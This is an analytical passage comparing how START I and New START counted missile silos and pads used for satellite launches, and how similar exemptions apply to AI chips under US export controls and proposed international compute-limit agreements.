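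Under the statements, no advance agreement was necessary, and the consultations would not impede legitimate commercial launches. A government that disliked a proposed site would have four months to raise its concerns, but it could not stop the other country from declaring the site.

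## New START's shift from exempting launchers to counting them

START I and its rules on space launch facilities expired on December 5, 2009. Russia and the United States signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010, the same day a Dnepr launched CryoSat-2 from Baikonur. The new treaty had no article about space launch and dealt with the subject mainly through its definitions of a launcher.

New START's treaty text set three central limits, which each side had to meet within seven years:

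- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads counted for them
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, both deployed and non-deployed

START I had no equivalent to the limit of 800, which negotiators added to New START late. In July 2009 the two presidents had agreed on only two limits, for delivery vehicles and their warheads. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the third limit was meant to constrain breakout. Without it, a country with many empty silos could have loaded missiles into them and quickly exceeded the other two limits.

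A leaked 2009 US diplomatic cable, 09STATE88259, contains draft definitions that still followed START I. They defined a deployed launcher as any silo other than a test silo, a training silo or a silo at a space launch facility. If the final treaty had limited only deployed forces, a silo used to launch satellites would again have been exempt from the treaty's limits.

### One silo under both treaties

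The final text still did not treat a launcher at a space launch facility as "deployed", but it classified it as a "non-deployed launcher of ICBMs", which counted toward the treaty's limit of 800. A silo at such a facility counted as non-deployed whether it was empty or held a rocket ready to fly. The same rule applied to mobile launchers at these facilities, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

The missile in the silo was a non-deployed ICBM. New START set no central limit on non-deployed missiles, so only the silo counted.

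The table shows how each treaty counted a silo holding an SS-18 with a satellite on top. Under START I, an SS-18 in an ordinary silo counted as one deployed missile with ten warheads.

| | START I, space launch facility | New START, space launch facility | New START, ordinary missile base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 0 of 1,600 | 0 of 700 | 1 of 700 |
| Warheads | 0 of 6,000 | 0 of 1,550 | 0 of 1,550 |
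| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | No such limit | 1 of 800 | 1 of 800 |
| Special caps on space launch | Used one place | None | None |
| Open to inspectors? | No | No | Yes |

New START also replaced START I's attributed warheads with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, so an SS-18 carrying a satellite at an ordinary base counted as zero warheads. Russia therefore had much less to gain from declaring a separate space launch facility. A declaration freed one of the 700 places and kept inspectors away, but did not lower the warhead count.

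An owner could not remove a Dnepr silo from the count by converting it, because conversion had to leave the silo unable to launch an ICBM, and a silo needed that ability to launch Dneprs. The treaty also had no procedure for converting missiles, so an SS-18 set aside for launching satellites remained an SS-18 under the treaty until it was launched or destroyed.

### Open pads stayed outside the limit

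New START classified soft-site launchers, such as open pads, as neither deployed nor non-deployed, and they did not count toward the treaty's limit of 800. Under START I, a pad at a space launch facility had at least counted toward the limit of 20 launchers at such facilities.

This mattered because the two countries launched their converted missiles differently. Dnepr flew from silos, each of which counted toward Russia's limit of 800. Minotaur flew from pads, which did not count toward the US limit. The United States had only soft-site launchers at its space launch facilities, so its total for those facilities was zero, according to the US analysis.

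The analysis does not explain the difference in treatment. The likely reason is that pads are more exposed than silos, which is probably also why START I set a lower cap on silos. A pad is a poor place to keep a weapon for years, but it could still launch one in a surprise attack. New START set no limit on the number of pads.

The treaty restricted launch pads indirectly. It classified an ICBM on a pad as non-deployed, and countries could keep non-deployed ICBMs only at certain kinds of declared site. A country could build a pad elsewhere, but it could not legally put an ICBM on it.

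### What the treaty dropped and kept

New START dropped the caps on space launch facilities, their launchers and the missiles kept beside those launchers. It also dropped the ban on placing such a facility inside an ICBM base and the rule that it had to be at least 100 kilometers from one.

New START therefore removed the conflict over Dombarovsky, the active SS-18 base from which Dnepr flew. Russia could declare one silo there to be a space launch facility without closing the base or redrawing its boundaries. The treaty set no outer boundaries for ICBM bases and allowed non-deployed launchers anywhere within a base. All six Dneprs launched after New START took effect in February 2011 flew from Dombarovsky.

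New START also dropped two of START I's bans on dangerous uses. START I had barred each side from flight-testing missiles with reentry vehicles at space launch facilities, and from building systems to put nuclear weapons into orbit or a fraction of an orbit.

Only a list of permitted locations remained, in Article IV(3). Non-deployed ICBM launchers were allowed only at nine kinds of declared site: space launch facilities, ICBM bases, test ranges, training sites, and the places where their owner built, loaded, stored, repaired, or converted and destroyed them. A similar list applied to non-deployed missiles, which could be in transit between sites for no more than 30 days.

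A country could keep ICBMs only at places it had declared as treaty facilities of any kind. The list therefore had a practical effect even without a cap, because a country could not hide converted missiles in an ordinary warehouse and later say they were for satellites.

New START also kept part of the first-stage rule. If a country stored and moved a type of missile in stages, as the United States did with every type it had, the first stage counted as the missile. The US analysis mentions "launch systems containing the first stage" of treaty missiles when it discusses telemetry, which suggests that the American side still expected the treaty to cover rockets like Minotaur.

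New START's published documents do not repeat START I's special exception for altered boosters. Under New START, a missile was a new type if it differed from every declared type in its number of stages or the propellant in any stage. It was also a new type if its overall length, or the length or diameter of its first stage, differed by more than 3 percent. Read literally, this definition made an SS-25 with an added stage a new type of ICBM.

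The consequences would have been mild, because a new type remained a "prototype" until its owner had launched more than 20 missiles of that type or deployed a launcher for it, and prototypes were non-deployed missiles, which had no central limit. The parties may also have settled the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), which replaced START I's JCIC, but the BCC's work was confidential.

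### Baikonur and other sites abroad

Many of START I's rules on space launch were in its agreed statements and in later documents from the JCIC. None of the ten agreed statements in Part Nine of New START's Protocol concerned space launch. Five were about bombers and submarines. The others dealt with rapid reloading, telemetry, five converted silos in California, non-nuclear objects on missiles, and customs duties.

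The Seventh Agreed Statement, on the California silos, shows what the parties could have done for space launch. The United States had turned five former ICBM silos at Vandenberg into launchers for missile defense interceptors. The statement required it to show Russian visitors that these silos could no longer launch ICBMs, and to do so again on request. No such demonstration was possible for a Dnepr silo, because it could still launch an ICBM.

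Foreign launch sites got less attention in New START than in START I. The treaty banned basing strategic arms outside a country's own territory and transferring them to other states. Its definitions and notification rules included a special arrangement for Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which the treaty documents call the Leninsk Test Range.

The United States and Russia treated Leninsk, in Kazakhstan, as a test range but did not list it in the treaty's database. Russia had to notify the United States within five days of moving an ICBM to Leninsk or back. While a missile was there, the database still listed it at the Russian site it had left. Russia told American negotiators that it kept ownership and control of the missiles throughout.

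The US analysis describes this arrangement as one for test launches and does not mention satellites. But the notification rule covered all movements of ICBMs to the range, so it would have applied to an SS-18 meant to carry a satellite.

The published documents do not settle whether silos at Leninsk counted toward Russia's limit of 800. A launcher at a test range was by definition a non-deployed launcher, which suggests that they did. But each side calculated its total from the database, and Leninsk was not in it.

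They also do not specify how the parties would have handled a new launch site in another country. Under START I, the owner of the missiles intended to consult the other parties 120 days before declaring one. New START had no such procedure, and its notification rule covered only foreign test ranges that a party had used while START I was in force, which in practice meant Leninsk.

### Inspections

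Inspectors still could not visit space launch facilities under New START. Each side could make ten Type One inspections a year, at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers, and eight Type Two inspections. The list of sites for Type Two inspections included test ranges, storage and repair facilities, training facilities and places where a country destroyed missiles, but not space launch facilities. Former space launch facilities were off limits too, because inspectors could check a former site for misuse only if it had been open to inspection before it closed.

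New START improved the records on space launch facilities. It required a unique identifying number on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, whereas under START I only mobile missiles had them. Each side declared how many missiles and non-deployed launchers it had at each facility, reported changes within five days and updated the whole database every six months.

If Russia moved an SS-18 from a storage facility to a space launch facility, the United States could compare the missile's number in the records for both sites and see that it was removed from the database after the launch. If inspectors later found a missile with that number at an ordinary base, they would know one of the declarations had been false. Tracking the numbers made it harder to swap missiles between the space program and the armed forces, but it could not reveal a missile that Russia had never declared.

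### Telemetry

New START required much less flight information than START I, whose telemetry rules covered every missile flight, including space launches. Under New START, the parties exchanged telemetry by mutual agreement, for an equal number of launches on each side and no more than five a year.

The two sides discussed the previous year's launches in the BCC and agreed on how many to share telemetry from. Each side then chose which of its launches to share, and could encrypt the telemetry from any launch it did not intend to share. A country could therefore keep its satellite launches private by leaving them out.

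New START's telemetry annex barred any exchange of telemetry from objects that a missile was delivering into the upper atmosphere or space. If Russia shared telemetry from a Dnepr launch, the data would therefore cover the rocket but not the satellite.

Because each side chose which launches to share data on, it could use satellite launches to avoid sharing data on weapons tests. Suppose a country launched eight missiles in a year, three to carry satellites and five to test weapons. If the two sides had agreed to exchange data on three launches each, that country could choose the three satellite launches. But the exchange depended on agreement every year, so the other side could respond by accepting a smaller number the next time.

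Telemetry was less important to New START overall, because the treaty did not limit throw-weight and let inspectors count reentry vehicles directly. But inspectors could not count anything at a space launch facility. Under START I, the other side had received flight data from every launch there, and New START did not guarantee a replacement for that data.

### How a whole missile type could leave the treaty

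Under Article III(6) of New START, if a country had eliminated or converted all the launchers for a type of ICBM or SLBM, the treaty no longer applied to missiles of that type. Under START I, such missiles became a "retired" type but remained subject to the treaty.

The change affected the Peacekeeper, which supplied the old motors for Minotaur IV. The United States had retired the missile in 2005, but some of its silos still existed when the parties signed New START. The treaty therefore listed it as an existing type, along with the Minuteman II used in Minotaur I. As long as any Peacekeeper silo remained, a stored Peacekeeper first stage counted as a non-deployed ICBM. It needed an identifying number, and the Air Force could keep it only at permitted sites.

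Once the United States destroyed its last Peacekeeper silo, those obligations would end for every Peacekeeper motor in storage. The pads used for Minotaur IV would probably not have prevented this, because the treaty's procedures for eliminating ICBM launchers covered only silos and mobile launchers. The United States could thus free a large stock of rocket motors by destroying empty silos it no longer wanted.

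Russia could not do the same for Dnepr and Rokot because it still had SS-18s and SS-19s on duty, so the same rule applied differently to the two countries' space rockets.

The rule is based on the idea that a missile without a launcher is hard to use in a war. This is generally true, but it applies less well to the Peacekeeper. The Air Force had deployed the missile in modified Minuteman silos, and it still had hundreds of Minuteman silos. Putting Peacekeepers back into silos would have taken a good deal of visible work, and the treaty's limits would have applied to the deployed missiles again. But Russia would have started with less information about the stored motors than it had before the type left the treaty.

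### One wide cap or several narrow ones

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the treaty's monitoring and verification as simpler and less expensive than START I's. For space launch, the numerical limits were simplified the most. The START I parties needed a new agreement in 2001 to allow two more silos. Under New START, a country that wanted two more silos for launching satellites could count them toward its overall limit of 800 without a new agreement.

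Counting also gave each government a reason to limit its space-launch silos. Under START I, a government could exempt such silos up to a special cap without giving up other launchers. Under New START, every space-launch silo took a place under the launcher limit that the government might want for a test launcher, an empty silo or a submarine in overhaul. The government had to decide whether the satellite business was worth that place, and the other side did not have to judge whether the launch plans were reasonable.

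Counting space launchers imposed little practical burden. In September 2022, in the last figures that both governments exchanged, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers and Russia declared 759. The United States was at the limit, but it used pads for space launches, and pads did not count. Russia could have added 41 launchers or bombers, more than three times the 12 silos and mobile launchers that START I had allowed at space launch facilities.

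A single wide cap has the disadvantage of permitting much larger concentrations. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers had 100 places left under the cap. If it had filled them all with SS-18 silos at space launch facilities and armed the missiles, it would have added 1,000 warheads, about 65 percent of the limit of 1,550. Under START I, 12 such silos could have added at most 120 warheads, or 2 percent of the limit. Russia had far fewer than 100 spare SS-18 silos, so this was never a realistic plan, but New START's space-launch rules did not prohibit it.

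A country could use the 100 places for the same breakout without a space program, by keeping 100 empty silos at its missile bases and loading them in a crisis. But a silo at a space launch facility could be readier for use, and New START still counted each kind as one launcher. A silo at a missile base was non-deployed only while it was empty, which inspectors could check. A silo at a space launch facility could hold a fueled missile and still be non-deployed, and inspectors could not look inside.

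START I's narrow caps dealt with this difference better because they applied directly to the places where missiles could be both uncounted and ready to launch. New START could have kept a low cap on silos at space launch facilities within the 800 without adding much complexity. The parties may have seen no need for one, since few customers were buying launches on converted missiles and Russia had more direct ways to add warheads, such as loading more onto deployed missiles.

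### Suspension and expiry

Both sides met New START's limits by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty to February 5, 2026, the only extension its text allowed. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspending it.

Russia said it would continue to respect the numerical limits, but it stopped sending the required data and would not accept inspections. The two governments had already paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In June 2023 the United States stopped sending its notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers.

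Inspectors had never had access to space launch facilities, so for those sites the loss of data mattered more than the loss of inspections. Each side now had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. The practical effect was limited, since Russia's last launch of a converted missile was in 2019 and only the United States was still launching converted missiles.

The treaty expired on schedule. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published when the six months were up, reported that Russia had proposed keeping the limits for a time but the United States had declined.

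In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). President Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*).

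The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A few rules that apply to converted boosters do not depend on New START. The 1988 agreement on missile launches requires Russia and the United States to notify each other before launching an ICBM or SLBM. It applied even to missiles outside New START, such as the American Trident I, so New START's expiry did not end it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, although it does not clearly cover a weapon that comes down before completing a full orbit. Export controls still restrict transfers to other countries, and American law restricts the use of surplus ICBMs to launch satellites.

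None of these rules limits how many converted boosters Russia or the United States may own, how many silos either country may use for them, or how many of the boosters either may rearm with nuclear warheads.

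## How AI rules and proposals exempt civilian compute

No treaty limits AI chips. The closest parallels to START's exemption for space launch are in US export controls, which restrict who can buy advanced chips, and in proposals for an international agreement. These controls and proposals separate permitted from restricted computing by the type of chip, the size of a cluster or training run, or what the chips are doing.

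The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, rates chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 15,824 (989 × 16).

### Gaming cards

Graphics cards for video games do much the same arithmetic as AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the control on AI chips, left out most gaming cards. A chip is exempt if its maker did not design or market it for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's. A data center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can need a license for export to China, depending on its performance per square millimeter.

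Nvidia's L4, a data center card, and its RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, are therefore treated differently even though they share a chip design. The L4 needs a license for export to China with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,900, while the gaming card doesn't need one even though it is faster, at about 2,600.

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more can still qualify for a license exception, but for China the exporter may have to notify BIS first. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) clarified which shipments need this notice. Nvidia's best gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded to the threshold with the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, which had a TPP of about 4,700, roughly a tenth lower.

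US law still distinguishes data center chips from other chips, but the exporter classifies its own product, so the exemption depends partly on how a company describes what it sells. BIS has limited this freedom by requiring companies that make or package advanced chips to presume that a chip is a controlled data center chip unless its designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows that it is not. A rule that took effect in November 2026 left designers from certain countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

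Little prevents buyers from changing how they use a chip after the sale. A gaming card keeps its classification when a buyer moves it from a desktop computer to a server. Separate rules restrict supplying chips to Chinese supercomputers, but they depend largely on what the seller knows. A buyer could also pool many exempt cards, although slow connections between them would make a large training run inefficient.

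### Small clusters and small training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use size to decide which compute is exempt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using existing AI. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks political support.

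Anyone could own a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the exemption would cover nearly all individuals and many small organizations. Larger clusters could operate only in monitored facilities.

Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if their machines could exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked on a job together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building. The draft also caps a cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small clusters.

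Other limits apply to the training run itself. They are stricter for further training of an existing model, because most of the work is already done.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | New model | Further training of an existing model | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 6 months |
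| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned | 6 months to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | More than 5 years |

Scher and colleagues argue that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be feasible. This is right for a new model, which would take five years to reach the banned level. The argument is less convincing for an existing model, because an exempt cluster could pass the lower limit of 10²³ in six months. Both times are calculated for chips working at 40 percent of their peak speed.

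The limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the draft would allow for a new model. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

A government would have to report every training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, including those by private companies. It would hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

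Under the draft, civilian purpose matters only in special cases. The technical body could authorize exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States and China could each veto any exception. The draft treats any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

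Large civilian clusters could still run existing models in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check that the chips weren't used for prohibited training. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips will later reduce the need for inspections. A government could abandon the agreement and start training on chips it already had, a risk Scher and colleagues accept in their draft to preserve civilian use. If governments instead dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

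A fixed size limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. Changes lasting longer than that would need approval from both the United States and China.

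The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide but exempted small quantities. Each recipient could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a license exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That equals about 1,700 H100s, more than 100 times the MIRI limit. The US government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

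### The H20, a chip suited to inference

US export controls have never had a general exemption for inference. For a time, however, the way BIS measured chips had a similar effect.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its controls in October 2023. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the relevant threshold of 2,400 and 15 percent of an H100's. But TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory, which the H20 did faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

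Memory speed matters for inference because a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's parameters (its internal numbers) for each token. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can generate text slightly faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic becomes an advantage.

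For training, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to do arithmetic as fast as one H100. This made large training runs expensive, but the export rules did not stop a Chinese owner from attempting them. Nobody had to declare whether the chips would run models or train them.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, neither of which the TPP threshold measured. The government changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

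### Reinforcement learning

The H20's limited arithmetic speed mattered less as developers used more reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters in this way. The model writes 400 billion tokens of answers, and the developer keeps the most useful 100 billion to learn from. The two steps take

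generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²² FLOP

learning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Generation accounts for 57 percent of the operations and probably a larger share of the time, because memory speed often limits how fast chips generate text. If chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed during generation and 40 percent during learning, generation takes 84 percent of the chip time. A chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic, like the H20, could do much of this work efficiently.

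The two steps can also happen in different places. At four bytes per token, all the answers in this example would fit on a two-terabyte drive. A company could generate them in one data center, send them to a smaller training cluster, and receive updated copies of the model in return. To an observer, the first data center might appear to be serving customers.

This makes it important to decide which operations count. In the example, the total of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP exceeds Scher and colleagues' limit for further training of an existing model, but the learning step alone does not. Their definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that generation should count too, but it does not explicitly cover generation in a separate data center. Their definition of a cluster helps, since machines that work on a job together count as one cluster wherever they are.

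One harder case is a company that stores its chatbot's answers to customers and decides months later to train a new model on them. When the chatbot generated the answers, the computing was ordinary civilian inference, and an inspector who watched every chip would have found nothing wrong.

An exemption for inference also makes sense only if existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if using a model could cause a catastrophe, or if a model could do much of the work of developing better AI, governments would have to control inference as well. Their draft is meant to stop training before models become that capable.

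### The H200 and the return to licenses

In January 2026, BIS opened the Chinese market to much more powerful chips. Under the new policy, officials review license applications case by case for chips below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth (BIS 2026).

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
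| B200, a newer Nvidia chip | about 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Upper limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory, so it is good at both training and inference. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 percent of their peak speed, could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 12 days.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the policy excludes restricted users and uses. BIS also limits a product's sales to China to half its US sales volume and requires checks to keep unauthorized customers from using the chips remotely. These conditions mainly restrict who gets the chips and how many, and do not distinguish inference from training. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to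 China and Macau*.

The strictness of a case-by-case policy depends on the officials who apply it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

China's import policy did more than the American conditions to keep H200 chips out of mainland China. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

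Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. It has since stopped shipping them and has no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 is therefore a poor test of whether license conditions can prevent misuse.

### Rented chips and recommender systems

BIS (2026) confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that exporters generally still needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips were delivered elsewhere. But Chinese companies could rent the same chips. BIS had taken the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

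BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products shown in online stores and the posts shown on social media. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. It did not exempt inference in general. BIS says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models, since either could help with cyber-espionage or weapons development. A Chinese company that only wants to run a chatbot for customers therefore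 has no exemption above the threshold.

This exemption is hard to check because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models and also need training. ByteDance, for example, develops chatbots and owns TikTok, which depends on recommendations. The operator of a data center that rents chips to such a company would need to know which kind of work each chip was doing.

BIS relies on exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns them. If a data center starts with an exempt use and later provides computing power for a restricted one, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips must get a license, regardless of who originally bought the chips. This legal barrier to changing the chips' use works only if someone notices the change and reports it, or if BIS finds out. Data centers that already supplied restricted customers above the threshold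 have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

The threshold also leaves room for substantial training. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 39 days to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which the MIRI draft bans new models. BIS adds together the computing power of data centers linked to work as a single system, but a Chinese company might rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected ones.

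The same rule includes an exemption based on ownership. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exemption is easier to verify than one for recommender systems, but checking ownership doesn't show what the chips are doing.

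### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, instead restricts AI systems according to what they can do. Its core definitions make no exception for civilian systems.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a superintelligent system. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would apply to a company that built such a system to find new medicines as well as to a weapons laboratory.

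The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would allow less capable civilian systems because of their limited abilities, not their purpose. The number that would qualify is disputed. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use, partly because it also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits.

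Congress had not passed the bill as of early December 2026. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

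## Applying the space-launch rules to AI chips

To deal with converted missiles, START I's negotiators counted a rocket by its first stage, capped the number of exempt launchers, matched missiles to launchers, kept launch sites away from missile bases, banned reentry-vehicle tests at those sites and required notice of changes. Each of these rules has a rough equivalent for AI chips, though several work much worse for chips than for rockets.

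In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how states had checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large training runs would be no harder than tasks states had already managed. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and starting with a limited system that governments can expand. Applying the space-launch rules to AI chips goes beyond Baker's conclusion and is an inference from the treaty texts, not an established argument in the literature on AI agreements.

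### Counting chips as START counted first stages

In a data center, the nearest equivalent to a first stage is the AI chip. A rule could count every chip above a certain performance, whether its owner uses it for training, for a chatbot or not at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar boundary between AI chips and other chips. Inspectors would locate the chips at the factory or in declared data centers and track them from then on, instead of trying to find secret data centers later. START I similarly began counting an ICBM when it left its production facility.

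But ten slow chips can do much of the work of one fast chip if their connections are good enough, whereas ten short-range rockets cannot deliver a warhead to another continent. An owner could therefore replace counted chips with a larger number of uncounted ones. Baker likewise notes that a rule on data centers works only if ordinary commercial chips offer no loophole.

Chips also differ in speed, so a count needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks computing trends, converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications. The difference is large for inference, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while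 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A treaty that counted H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth. It would also have missed some growth in training capacity, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text.

A count would also have to include chips in storage, much as START I restricted spare missiles. For example, the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days if someone installed them all and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed.

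### How large an exemption could be

START I's 20 space launchers equaled 1.25 percent of the delivery vehicles each side could deploy. To see what a similar share of AI chips could do, start with 100,000 H100-equivalents working at 40 percent of peak speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to the Epoch AI essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). An exemption for 1.25 percent of them would cover 250,000, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days. If the stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it passed 30 million around the start of November, and 1.25 percent of it would now need about eight days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast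 as the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

A run of that size is enough for a leading model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that some of these models set new performance benchmarks.

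In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that one of the strongest models might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that newer methods might produce an equally good model with a third of that. Even the larger training run would take only about five weeks on 250,000 chips.

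The same percentage mattered much less for missiles, where it came to at most 3.3 percent of START I's warhead limit. Warheads add up one by one, but a single successful training run produces a complete model, which its developer can copy. Running the copies still takes chips, so a country with more chips keeps an advantage in how many it can run, but not in the quality of the model.

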